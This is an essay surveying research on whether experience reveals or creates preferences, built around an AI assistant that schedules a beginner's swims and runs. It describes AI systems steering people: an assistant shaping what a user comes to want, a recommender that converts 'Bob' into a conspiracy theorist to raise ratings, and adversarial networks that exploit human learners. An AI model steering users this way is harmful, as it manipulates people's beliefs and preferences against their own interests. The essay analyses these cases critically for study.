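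A more patient beginner could protect themselves by continuing to swim. After two bad swims, they should still think there is a one in eight chance that swimming is better than running. (With this prior, the probability that the true rate exceeds 0.5 is 0.5³.) Someone who expects to exercise for decades has a lot to gain if it is, and little to lose from another swim. *Preference discovery and experimentation* (Cooke, 2017) formalizes this tradeoff, in which a person may choose something they expect to enjoy less because of what they will learn from it. At ordinary hours, it would take only five more swims on average for the number of good swims to equal the number of bad ones.

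But people often don't try enough options to find out what they prefer. In *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019), 646 people played an online game in which they bought fictional fruits for points. Each fruit had a fixed value for each player, between 50 and 80 points, and bread was always worth 65. Players saw a rough guess of each fruit's value and learned the true value by buying one. After 20 rounds, only about half had tried everything. About a third had tried every fruit that looked better than bread but had missed at least one that really was better.

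The players also became too pessimistic. Their guesses were about right on average at the start, but about 2 points too low after 20 rounds. This happened because people buy the things they overrate and find out the truth, but don't buy the things they underrate, so they don't learn that they were wrong. No assistant had steered these players, so two bad swims could have a similar effect on a beginner who planned their own month. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025), a later paper by the same economists, concludes that such learning is less likely for people who are poor, impatient or averse to risk, and for things that are rare or expensive.

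Someone who wanted to prevent learning could use subtler methods than crowded hours. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer who experiences goods in bundles chosen by a provider. She notices only how pleasant the whole bundle was, and estimates the worth of each good from everything she has consumed. As in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, she learns from surprise, but here she spreads each surprise over several goods.

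Suppose the beginner underrates a swim by 2 points and overrates the sauna by 2. A visit that includes both will be as pleasant as they expect, on average, so even weekly visits would give them no systematic reason to correct either mistake. If the assistant then made the swims longer, the visits would be better than expected, but the beginner might not know which part made them better and could end up overrating the sauna even more. Della Lena and colleagues show that trying each good alone is the best way to learn, and that a provider who doesn't know what the consumer has misjudged can still slow her learning by repeating the combinations that already dominate her experience.

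### Finding a liking or making one

After the two bad swims, the beginner says, "I prefer running." On one reading, they are wrong, because they have a fixed liking for swimming that would show in 70% of ordinary sessions, and they haven't discovered it yet.

The discovered preference hypothesis, which the economist Charles Plott proposed in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), holds that people have stable tastes but may have to learn them through experience, so their early choices can be inconsistent or mistaken. With practice and feedback, their choices should come to reflect what they really like. Delaney and colleagues cite an experiment that fits this prediction. People who repeatedly faced the Allais paradox, a set of choices known to produce inconsistency, became more consistent if they saw the results of their choices, but not if they only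 repeated the choices.

The hypothesis is close to the view that only beliefs change, except that the beginner's false belief is about their own tastes rather than about pools or running shoes. They can even have a genuine preference that rests on such a belief. Chapman and Gneezy give the example of someone trying sushi for the first time, who may have preferred not to eat raw fish until then. If they like it, then on the discovery reading, tasting it corrected the false belief behind their old preference.

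On the other reading, the beginner had no settled liking to find, and the sampling helped to create one. This reading draws on psychological research that began with how people answer questions about what they want. In *The construction of preference* (1995), Slovic argues that people often construct their preferences as they express them. The main evidence is preference reversals, in which two equivalent ways of asking produce opposite rankings. Typically, people choose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over a bet with a small chance of a large one, but put a higher price on the second bet. If they had consulted a ranking already in their heads, the way of asking shouldn't have mattered. A book of the same name, edited by Lichtenstein and Slovic, examines whether we must sometimes construct our preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available, including misleading ones.

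If this is true of the beginner, they built their preference for running partly from the experience of the two swims. The assistant would then have influenced what the beginner came to want, without hiding a truth about what they wanted.

But most of the evidence for construction doesn't directly support this, because it concerns the minutes in which someone answers a question, not the effects of a month of experience. Simon et al. (2008) even suggest that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand, without binding themselves in later decisions. If the beginner's preference is like that, it might not last until the next time someone asks. The construction reading can explain why they stay out of the pool for years only if the preference persists, and repeated experience may be a better source of a lasting preference than a single question. *Constructive Alignment*, by Kanwal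 and Tran, considers this longer timescale.

Reversals don't refute the discovery reading either. In the model of Della Lena and colleagues, the consumer's tastes never change and she learns rationally from her experience. Her evaluations can still shift and contradict one another, because she has experienced some goods mainly in combination. An observer may think she is constructing her preferences when she is estimating fixed ones. Stable behavior is also ambiguous, because, as Delaney and colleagues point out, people who have stopped trying new things will choose consistently whether or not they have discovered what they like. Separating the two readings would take more careful tests than watching the beginner's choices.

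### What the bandit takes for granted

The assistive bandit assumes the discovery reading. At the start of the game, the model draws the parameters that set each arm's payoff probabilities, and neither the person nor the assistant can alter them. Chan and colleagues introduce the model by observing that "our preferences change with experience and time", but only the person's learned estimates of each arm's value change in it. The reward function stays fixed by assumption, as it does in models of opponent shaping.

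The result changes if each swim alters the beginner's chance of enjoying the next one. Suppose they start out enjoying half of all swims and half of all runs, and each good swim raises their chance of enjoying swimming by 0.1 while each bad one lowers it by 0.1. After two bad swims, the chance really is 0.3, so they are right to prefer running. If both swims had been good, it would have been 0.7 and they would have been right to prefer swimming.

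Regret is hard to define in this version because it compares what the person did with the best arm, and which arm is best depends on what the person has already done. "They would have been better off swimming" is true of the person they would have become after two good swims, but not of the beginner they are now, who would dislike most of their swims.

The trial days also lose part of their justification. In the original model, an assistant that overrides the beginner's request for a run is helping them find out what they like. If the swims also change how much they enjoy swimming, the assistant is partly deciding what they will like. This may still benefit them, for example by giving them a hobby they can keep up with bad knees. But the assistant can't defend the decision by saying that they preferred swimming all along.

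Later theoretical work has relaxed the assumption only partly. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets a person's preferences differ from one round to the next, but it fixes the whole sequence before the game begins, so the assistant has to keep up with changes it can't cause. This could describe a beginner whose tastes follow the seasons, but not one whose taste for swimming depends on how the first few swims went.

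Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption of fixed payoffs in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*. Participants read 50 comics, ten from each of five series, and rated their enjoyment of each from 1 to 9. One group of 40 rotated through the five series, while another of 38 read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. Both groups read the same comics, so their average ratings should have been similar if payoffs were fixed.

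The difference was statistically significant for three of the five series. The largest was 0.57 points, for a liberal political comic that people enjoyed more when the series rotated. The order of experience therefore seems to affect enjoyment even within half an hour. But people who read comics every day gave higher ratings to all five series when the series came in blocks, while the others gave higher ratings when they rotated. These subgroups had only 16 to 23 people each, so the contrast could partly reflect who happened to be in each group.

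These results count against a bandit model in which each series has one fixed payoff distribution, but they don't show that the participants' fundamental preferences changed. Someone who always likes variety will enjoy the tenth comic from a series less than the first, without any change in taste. A defender of the discovery reading could treat the order of the comics as part of the outcome, but the same move threatens to make the claim of fixed tastes empty.

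### When trying something changes the person who tries it

Some experiences can't be treated as samples of a fixed liking. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they couldn't have learned without having it, as a first taste of durian does. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes what the person cares about most. Having a first child is often transformative in both ways.

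In Paul's best-known example, people have one chance to become vampires, and the change is irreversible. Everyone who has accepted recommends it and says that nobody can understand beforehand what being a vampire is like. But they now judge their new lives by vampire standards.

Paul argues that someone facing a transformative choice can't weigh the outcomes the way standard decision theory requires. Before the experience, they don't know what the outcome would be like for them, so they have no basis for valuing it. Afterward, they could value it, but the experience may have changed their standards.

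The bandit model depends on conditions that the choice to have a child doesn't meet. A prospective parent can't try having a child and then go back to being childless. It isn't clear what prior they should start from, and the choice may change the reward parameters.

Marge plausibly liked frog legs all along and only had to discover it, because very little about her changed apart from her opinion of them. A defender of discovery could say the same about the delighted new parent's liking for parenthood, but this is much less plausible when the experience remakes the person. If being disposed to love something after it has changed you counts as already liking it, then someone who would come to love a cult after a year inside it likes the cult now. Most people would want to say that the year in the cult created the liking.

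Another reply is to use other people's experience as the missing prior. If 70% of parents are glad that they had children, a prospective parent could start from a probability of 0.7 and adjust it for how much they resemble those parents. This is evidence worth considering. But the parents are glad by standards that parenthood may have given them, so someone who now cares about other things can't learn from the figure whether they should want to acquire those standards. Voorhoeve's artist has the same difficulty with the satisfied banker.

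The construction reading explains the change in standards better, but it omits what new parents discover. They learn what having a child is like, and they could have been wrong about it beforehand. So a transformative experience seems to involve both discovery and construction, and it may be impossible to say how much of the new preference came from each.

Paul's own proposal is that people can choose such experiences for the sake of revelation, because they want to find out what their lives and preferences would become. Someone helping with the decision could ask beforehand whether the person wants this. The experience would not yet have changed the person answering, as it would have by the time they endorsed the choice afterward.

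A trial swim is nowhere near as drastic as this. But a year of marathon training can change who someone sees, when they sleep and what they are proud of, and an assistant could lead the beginner into those changes one morning at a time. Paul's examples are mostly big decisions that people know they are making. The beginner might change just as much without ever facing a choice about it, because each day the assistant scheduled only another run.

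## Whether choices can show which of the two has changed

Suppose that after the month the beginner nearly always runs. The new behavior could come from a new belief about swimming, a new preference or a habit. Some researchers doubt that anyone can reliably separate these in practice, and model them all as one thing.

### One variable for the whole mind

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, start from the Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model of step-by-step choice. In an MDP, taking action a in state s leads to a new state s′ with some probability and earns a reward R(s, a, s′), which never changes. Their Dynamic Reward MDP adds a variable θ for the person doing the evaluating. The probabilities become

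T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

so an action can change the person as well as the world. The reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same event can be good by one θ and bad by another. In the models of opponent shaping, θ stood for the parameters of a policy. Here it stands for the person's whole cognitive state, meaning everything inside them that affects how they evaluate an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.

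In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he goes back to his old self once the system stops. Bob rates being shown this material at −100 as his original self and at +100 as a conspiracy theorist.

Suppose the system shows Bob the material on each of three turns. The first turn earns −100, because the original Bob is still judging. The other two earn +100 each, because the converted Bob judges them, for a total of 100. Leaving him alone earns 10 a turn, or 30. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him, even though he objected at the start. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks have roughly this incentive, since each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. The total would be −300 if the original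 Bob judged all three turns, and +300 if the conspiracy theorist did.

These numbers would be the same whether Bob's beliefs or his preferences had changed, because θ changes in both cases. Perhaps he has always wanted to watch things that are true and now thinks that the conspiracy videos are true, in which case only his beliefs have changed. Or perhaps he knows the videos are nonsense and has come to love the thrill.

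Carroll and colleagues use a single variable for a practical reason. They informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available reward-learning technique would produce if applied to that person now. These techniques fit a reward function to people's choices or ratings, and they generally assume that people are fully informed and pick better options more often than worse ones. Both assumptions are often false. A technique may therefore infer from people's clicks that they like clickbait, or from a weak chess player's moves that the player is trying to lose. The resulting reward function reflects beliefs, biases and moods as well as preferences, and the technique cannot separate them.

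The same thing happens in models of how people travel. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring what travelers want from the routes they take, warns that a learned reward can reflect travelers' beliefs and constraints if the model leaves these out. If a method that left out beliefs were applied to the beginner's choices, it would infer a lower reward for swimming whether the beginner had stopped caring about a good swim or only expected fewer of them.

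Carroll and colleagues concede that a change due only to beliefs, or to a passing state such as being full after breakfast, should generally not count as a change in the reward function. But they doubt that anyone can separate such changes from changes in preferences. One way would be to correct a person's feedback for every bias, which would require a complete model of human error. The other would be to put the person in a state where they make no errors, and one philosophical version of that ideal requires omniscience.

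This is a strong argument against hoping to recover everything a person truly wants, but a much weaker one when the question is about one beginner and one pool. To find out whether a false belief about swimming explains why the beginner runs, someone has to correct that belief, but the beginner can stay ignorant of nearly everything else.

The distinction also seems worth drawing, as another of their examples suggests. An AI personal trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, to work out. She rates the nudge at −100 while tired and at +100 once energized. Her case is mathematically identical to Bob's, yet many people would favor the original Bob's evaluation and the energized Diana's. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the structure of the model may not be enough to settle whose evaluation should count. Part of the difference is probably that Bob seems to have acquired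 false beliefs and Diana doesn't, which θ does not show.

### Different minds, same choices

The difficulty is easy to reproduce with the beginner. Suppose that a good session of either kind is worth 1 to them and that they expect half of their runs to be good, so a run is worth 0.5. This time, suppose they also start with an accurate estimate of swimming, 0.7, and therefore prefer to swim. After the month, a swim is worth only 0.25 to them. Two quite different changes could have done this:

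changed belief: 0.25 × 1 = 0.25

changed preference: 0.7 × 0.357 ≈ 0.25

In the first case, the assistant's crowded sessions have lowered the person's estimate of how many swims will be good, but they value a good swim as much as before. In the second, they still expect 70% of swims to be good but value a good swim less, perhaps because they have come to care about being outdoors. In both cases they prefer running, valuing it at 0.5 and swimming at 0.25.

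A longer record of choices wouldn't help. If the beginner chose somewhat randomly, following the exponential rule that LOQA assumes for its learner, they would swim about 44% of the time in both cases, however many mornings were recorded. Choices could also hide a preference if they come from habit. The beginner might still value a swim at 0.7 but put on their running shoes every morning before giving it any thought.

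Economists and computer scientists call this an identification problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the methods both fields use to infer what people want from sequences of choices. Even if people choose as well as they can, their policy contains too little information to separate their preferences from their beliefs. With two states and two actions, a policy has 2 free numbers, while the rewards, beliefs and weight on the future that could produce it have 11, by Rawat and Rust's count.

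Researchers often fill the gap by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This assumption could be badly wrong for a steered learner. An analyst who made it would set the beginner's estimated chance of a good swim at the true 0.7 and calculate that a good swim was worth only 0.357 to them. The analyst would then report a changed preference, even if the assistant had changed only a belief.

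One can also fix the rewards and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that did this. One can reasonably assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, so where they aim reveals how they think each serve affects their chances. The same approach could work for the beginner. A researcher could offer them a choice between winning £10 if their next ordinary swim is good and winning £10 if a coin lands heads. Someone who puts the chance of a good swim at 0.25 should take the coin, and someone who puts it at 0.7 should take the swim, however little they now care about swimming. The main weakness is that the beginner decides whether the swim was good, and could lie to win the money.

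### When the person may also be irrational

All of this assumes that people choose sensibly given what they want and believe. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy:

p(R) = π

The planner contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. An observer sees only π and wants to recover R.

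Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because some planner would turn that reward function into that policy. For example, a beginner who always runs could like running and choose sensibly, like swimming and always choose the worst option, or choose without regard to what they like.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the absurd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any sensible account of a person can be changed by reversing the reward function and having the planner seek low rewards instead of high ones. The new program is barely longer, but its reward function represents the opposite of what the person wants.

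Some absurd accounts of what a person wants are probably even simpler than the sensible one. "This person wants nothing and just does what they do" requires only a description of the person's behavior. The sensible account must also include many details about human error, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

Watching the person in more situations doesn't solve the problem either, since the proof holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as reasonable behavior or a likely preference, and that observation alone can't supply them.

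In practice, people make such assumptions about one another all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, whose hand beats every hand her opponent could have except one. The opponent bets very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the favorable odds. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and take their confidence as a sign that they hold the one winning hand. The two motives are opposites, but each comes with a belief that makes calling the right move.

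In a footnote, they say one could tell in practice by watching what Alice does when she knows the other player's hand. If she knows that hers is better, she will call if she wants the money and fold if she wants to lose. They add that this test already relies on normative assumptions, because it assumes Alice acts sensibly on what she knows.

So no test can prove what the beginner wants to someone willing to believe that the beginner always aims for the worst. But that doubt applies to every claim about anyone's mind, including the claim that the beginner liked swimming in the first place. If we assume that the beginner usually picks what they expect to suit them better, and that they can understand a simple factual statement, we can learn a lot by intervening as well as observing.

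### Five tests

The table shows five such tests for a beginner who has switched from swimming to running. In the habit case, they still think swimming would suit them better. In the devaluation test, they also stop for a pastry on their runs, as in the earlier café example.

| Test | Changed belief | Changed preference | Mere habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell them, credibly, that 70% of ordinary swims are good | Swims again | Still runs | Still runs at first |
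| Let them swim at ordinary hours, with nobody steering | Is pleasantly surprised, then swims again | Isn't surprised, and still prefers running | Isn't surprised, and drifts back to running |
| Make the pastry unappealing | Stops if the pastry was the reason to run | Stops, unless they now want running itself | Keeps running at first |
| Move them to a new town with a similar indoor pool | Swims if they blamed the old pool, runs if they blamed swimming | Still runs | Swims, once the old cues are gone |
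| Ask which activity is better by the standard they had before the month | Running, by the old standard and the new | Swimming by the old standard, running by the new | Swimming, by both |

It makes sense to use several tests, because no single one reliably separates all three cases. For example, news about the pool separates a changed belief from a changed preference or a habit, but it doesn't separate the last two, because a person in either case will keep running.

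### Correcting the belief

In the illustration, if the beginner's belief has changed, credible news that 70% of ordinary swims are good raises the value of a swim from 0.25 to 0.7. That is more than the 0.5 they get from a run, so they go back to the pool. If their preference has changed instead, they already expect 70% of swims to be good, so the news leaves the value of a swim at 0.25.

This is probably the best test to try first, because it can correct the belief without giving the beginner a month of new experiences that might change what they want. Carroll and colleagues similarly suggest that one could evaluate an AI system's actions by the judgments a person would make with correct beliefs.

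The test can fail if the beginner doesn't fully accept the news. They may believe that most people enjoy 70% of their swims but suspect, after two miserable swims, that they are an exception. If they give the figure for other people the same weight as their own two swims, their new estimate is the average of 0.7 and 0, or 0.35. They will keep running, and the tester may wrongly conclude that their preference changed.

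A mixed change can mislead the tester in the same way. Suppose the month lowered the beginner's estimate to 0.5 and also halved what a good swim is worth to them. A swim is again worth 0.25. After the news it is worth 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, which is still less than a run, so the beginner's choice stays the same even though a false belief partly explained it. The tester would detect this with a finer measure, such as asking what difference in quality between the runs and the swims would make the beginner indifferent, and seeing whether the news changed the answer.

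News can also change a preference directly, as it did for the beginner who couldn't bear the water after hearing about a drowning. If good news about the pool irrationally made someone fonder of swimming, they would return and the tester would wrongly attribute this to the corrected belief. And in many cases nobody has a true figure to give. The tester can check the pool's timetable to see when it is crowded, but has no record of how much this beginner would enjoy it when it is quiet.

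### Letting them try again

If nobody knows the true figure, the beginner can find it out by swimming at ordinary hours. Suppose they begin from the earlier tally, which gave an estimate of 0.25 after two bad swims. If seven of the next ten swims are good, the estimate becomes

(1 + 7) / (2 + 12) ≈ 0.57

which is enough to make them prefer swimming. A beginner whose preference had changed would find that seven swims in ten were good, just as they expected, and would still rather run.

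But ten pleasant swims could also change what the beginner wants. They might come to like swimming because it was paired with pleasant things, as in evaluative conditioning, or because they chose it. Kanwal and Tran note that choosing changes liking mostly when people's initial preferences are weak or uncertain, which describes a beginner well. A return to the pool is therefore weak evidence that the problem was a false belief. Asking the beginner to predict how good each swim will be would help distinguish the two explanations. Their first predictions should be too low if they held a false belief, but about right from the start if their preference changed.

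Laboratory studies of habit have used a related test, in which people learn from experience that an action is no longer worth taking. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) trained people over three days to press keys when they saw particular shapes. A press earned coins 60% of the time, and not pressing earned nothing. One shape appeared in four times as many training blocks as another, so it should have produced the stronger habit. During the test, pressing still earned coins 60% of the time, but not pressing now earned them 90% of the time.

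None of the three experiments found that extra practice made people slower to adjust when the rule changed. In the first, the rate of pressing fell from 0.90 to 0.38 for the heavily practiced shape and from 0.88 to 0.36 for the other. This suggests that a few days of repetition don't stop people from responding to new experience, though years of it might. People also differed widely in whether they noticed the change. Someone who kept pressing may have had a false belief about what pressing did, so persistence isn't enough to show that a person is acting from habit.

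### Taking away the reward

*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains the logic of outcome devaluation, the classic test for habit. A person or animal learns an action that earns a reward. The experimenter then makes the reward unattractive, for example by pairing a food with a toxin, and lets the learner perform the action again without delivering the reward. Because no reward arrives, the learner can't discover during the test that the action has become pointless. If they act for the sake of the reward, they should stop anyway. If they carry on, the standard conclusion is that the action has become a habit.

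One could put the beginner off pastries and see whether they still run past the café. This test separates habit from purposeful action well, but it can't easily separate a changed belief from a changed preference. Someone who runs for the pastry will stop, whether they took up running because they learned where the café was or because they acquired a taste for pastries.

A tester who uses devaluation can even mistake a new fundamental preference for a habit. Suppose a beginner started running to earn pastries and has since come to love running itself. They will keep running when the pastries lose their appeal, just as someone running out of habit would. A tester who devalued only the pastries would wrongly conclude that the beginner no longer had a reason to run.

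Researchers have also had trouble producing habits that the test can detect in people. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained people to press keys for snacks, then had them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. People with three days of training kept pressing for that snack, while people with one day cut back. Three later studies failed to replicate the difference. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to induce habits in the laboratory.

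Some researchers concluded that one day of training is enough to form a habit, because many people kept pressing after only one. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the food. They may have wanted a snack for later, or may have stopped eating before they were full to finish the experiment sooner. The researchers therefore used money instead. They trained 107 students for one day or three, then told them that one of the two outcomes would now cost them money.

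Most students, 71 of the 107, sharply cut back on the response that now lost money. The other 36 adjusted less, but they also rated the losing outcome as more pleasant than the rest did. Apparent habits were also more common among students who had misunderstood the instructions. Longer training, if anything, made people more flexible. Of the 52 students with three days of training, 40 were in the group that adjusted well, compared with 31 of the 55 with one day. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalyzed the data from two of the earlier snack studies and again found that people changed their behavior less when the snack had lost less of its appeal.

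So a tester should check that the beginner no longer wants pastries before calling their running a habit. A person who seems to be acting mechanically may be pursuing something they still want or mistakenly expect to get.

The test can also miss habits that exist. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which one group practiced matching keys to pictures 4,000 times over four days, while another practiced only about 40 times. Both groups then learned a new rule that swapped two of the keys. When people had to answer very quickly, the heavily practiced group made more of the old responses. When they had more than about 0.6 seconds, the groups didn't differ. Similarly, a beginner who says over lunch that they would rather swim may still go running out of habit at six the next morning.

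Different tests for habit may not measure the same thing. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, compared six tasks, including devaluation and tests in which the link between action and reward changed. They found no evidence that the measures were related to each other or to the habits people reported in daily life. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* compared devaluation with swapped responses like those in Hardwick's experiment, and found that time pressure affected the two differently. Nebe and colleagues also found that people could form habits by repeating a choice that never earned a reward. If so, a month of scheduled runs could have made running habitual even if the beginner enjoyed none of them, and then there might be no reward for a test to take away.

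### Changing the setting

Habits depend on cues, such as shoes by the door or a particular alarm. If the beginner moves to another town and starts swimming instead, they may have been running only because of the old cues. A preference for running should survive the move if the new town offers the same kinds of runs and swims.

That condition is easy to overlook in the illustration, where the beginner came to care about being outdoors. If the new town has a lake, they may swim there every day. A tester could mistake this for the end of a habit, when it follows from their new preference. A new indoor pool would be a fairer test. Even then, a false belief could produce either result. A beginner who thinks "that pool is always crowded" will try the new one, but one who thinks "I don't enjoy swimming" will still avoid it.

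This test has some formal support. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that an observer can work out a person's rewards, up to an added constant, by watching them in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. Suppose the beginner knows that 90% of swims at the new pool are good. If a good swim is still worth 1 to them, swimming there is worth 0.9 and they will swim, but if a good swim is worth 0.357, swimming there is worth only about 0.32 and they will run.

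The calculation works only if the beginner knows the figure for the new pool. The tester may have to tell them, and the test then has the same problems as supplying information. The calculation also assumes that the beginner chooses well in both places. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof means that without some such assumption, testing the beginner in a hundred new towns would be no better than testing them in one.

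### Judging by the earlier standard

A tester could also ask the beginner directly: "Going by what you wanted from exercise before the month, would running or swimming suit you better now?" If only their belief has changed, their old and new standards are the same, and running seems better by both, 0.5 to 0.25. If their preference has changed, a swim is worth 0.7 by the old standard, more than a run, but only 0.25 by the new one, less than a run. Someone with a habit will say that swimming is better by both standards.

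In theory, this is the only one of the five tests that gives a different result in each of the three cases. But it depends on people knowing and accurately reporting what they used to want. They may assume that they always wanted what they want now, which would make a changed preference look like a changed belief. Armstrong and Mindermann point to evidence that people's assessments of their own values vary with something as trivial as question order. Kanwal and Tran treat asking as itself an intervention. Asking a beginner about their old love of swimming may revive it.

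A record from before the month would avoid the problem of memory. But if the beginner had only written "I prefer swimming", the note would mix what they wanted with what they then believed about pools. Carroll and colleagues' model has the same limitation, because judging Bob's later life by his original θ uses his old beliefs and moods along with his old preferences. The useful comparison combines the old preferences with the best information available now. For that, the note would have to describe what the beginner wanted from a session, such as quiet, company or fresh air, and how much each mattered.

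A beginner who hadn't yet formed a view about whether fresh air mattered more than quiet would have had no earlier standard to record.

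## Experiments that steered how people learn

In most experiments that deliberately steered how people learn, a computer decided which of a person's choices to reward, and the researchers counted how often the person chose the option the computer was programmed to encourage. These experiments are the closest human counterparts of opponent shaping, because the computer picked each reward for its effect on the person's later choices. They leave little doubt that a program can steer people, but they offer much less evidence on whether people wanted anything different afterward, because hardly any of the researchers checked.

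### Practicing on a model of the learner

Some shaping programs can read their opponent's parameters, which nobody can do with a person. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) instead built a model that predicted a person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. The model was a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running memory of what has happened so far, and they fitted it to choices that people had made under ordinary conditions. They then trained a second network, the adversary, against the model until it could push the model's choices toward a target. After that, they used the adversary on new people.

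The researchers tried this on three tasks, with volunteers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

| Task | People behind the model | New people tested | Limit on the adversary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | Exactly 25 rewards on each square | 70% of choices went to the target square |
| Pressing a key for one shape but not for another | 770 | 139 | 90% of trials must call for a press | 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random |
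| Investing money with a partner | 232 | 209 with a greedy adversary, 155 with a fair one | Repay 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% | The greedy adversary earned more than random repayments did, and the fair one left a smaller gap between the players |

In the squares task, people saw a smiling or a sad face after each of 100 choices, and a smile was worth one cent. The adversary had to decide what each square would pay before the person chose. Each square had 25 rewards, so neither was better, but people still chose the target square more than twice as often as the other.

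The adversary achieved this mostly through timing. It rewarded the target early, and once a person had settled there, it placed the other square's rewards at moments when the person was unlikely to choose it. For example, some simulated learners tended to return to the target immediately after trying the other square and getting nothing, so the adversary learned to put a reward on the other square just as they left it.

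Some invented numbers show how well this can work. Suppose a person has a 90% chance of choosing the target on half of the trials and a 50% chance on the rest. They will choose the target about 70 times and the other square about 30 times. If the adversary places all its rewards on trials where the chance is 90%, the person can expect to find

target: 25 × 0.9 = 22.5 rewards in 70 choices, or 32%

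other: 25 × 0.1 = 2.5 rewards in 30 choices, or 8%

Each square actually paid on 25% of trials. Like the beginner whose trial swims fell at crowded hours, this person would draw a reasonable conclusion from a sample someone else had picked.

The key-pressing task is less like learning what one likes. People had to press the space bar for a common shape and hold back for a rare one, and the adversary chose only the order of the shapes. It put more of the rare ones late in the 350 trials, when people tend to slip. The steering led people to make two extra mistakes without making them want to press the bar, which fits the view that only behavior changes.

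In the investment task, a person received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could send any of them to the adversary. The experimenter tripled whatever they sent, and the adversary decided how much to return. If the person sent 10, the adversary received 30, and returning a third of that left both with 20. The fair adversary aimed for roughly equal earnings over the whole game. The greedy one made generous repayments at first, cut them sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. The simplest explanation is that the investors wanted money throughout and came to trust an adversary that would later exploit them. Garcia Segura and colleagues likewise found that one language model could learn to exploit another.

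All of these measurements come from the tasks themselves. Dezfouli and colleagues don't report telling anyone about the adversary and then letting them choose again, or asking people afterward which square they preferred. So we can't tell from their results whether a brief explanation would have changed the 70% figure.

People also differ in how they respond to the adversary. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted very small recurrent networks to choices in a two-option task and a key-pressing task, and classed 36% of people as resistant. They also looked at where a person's tendency to choose an option would settle if the option kept giving no reward. Under the adversary, this resting point rose from −0.24 to 1.11 in log-odds, which would correspond to the chance of choosing the option rising from 44% to 75%. They conclude that the adversary reshapes the whole pattern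 of a person's decisions, not just their choices on individual trials.

If that is right, experience may have changed the settings of people's learning, as the studies of volatile casinos suggested. But a fitted network only describes how people behaved under one pattern of rewards. The fit could look quite different after a hundred trials of unusual rewards even if a person's learning rule hadn't changed, so I would want to test the same people again under ordinary conditions before drawing that conclusion.

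### Choosing the right model of the learner

An adversary trained to steer one kind of learner can do much worse against another. In simulations by Dezfouli and colleagues, the adversary built for people got their model of people to choose the target 76.4% of the time, but got a standard artificial learner to do so only 55.2% of the time. The adversary trained on the artificial learner succeeded about 73% of the time against that learner and 58.1% against the model of people.

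The squares task came from the Choice Engineering Competition, which Dan and Loewenstein announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). They wanted to know whether mathematical models of learning could steer people better than psychological intuition. Entrants designed reward schedules for the task. In the "static" track, the schedule was fixed in advance. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ such schedules, so finding the best one requires some theory of which sequences work. In the "dynamic" track, a program could adjust the schedule in response to each person's choices.

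Before the competition, Dan and Loewenstein ran simulations with an artificial chooser that used Q-learning. It updated its estimate of each option's value much as the Rescorla–Wagner rule does and favored the option with the higher estimate. A fixed schedule optimized for this chooser made it pick the target 64% of the time. An intuitive schedule, with the target's rewards all at the start and the other option's at the end, reached 55%. A schedule optimized for CATIE, a model of learning that didn't match the chooser, did slightly worse at 53%. Dynamic schedules reached 70% when optimized for Q-learning and 52% when optimized for CATIE.

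People were less like the Q-learner. In the competition, reported in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025), the approach based on mathematical models was the most successful. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the best schedule was based on CATIE, the model that had been wrong for the artificial chooser. That schedule beat those based on Q-learning and those based on intuition alone.

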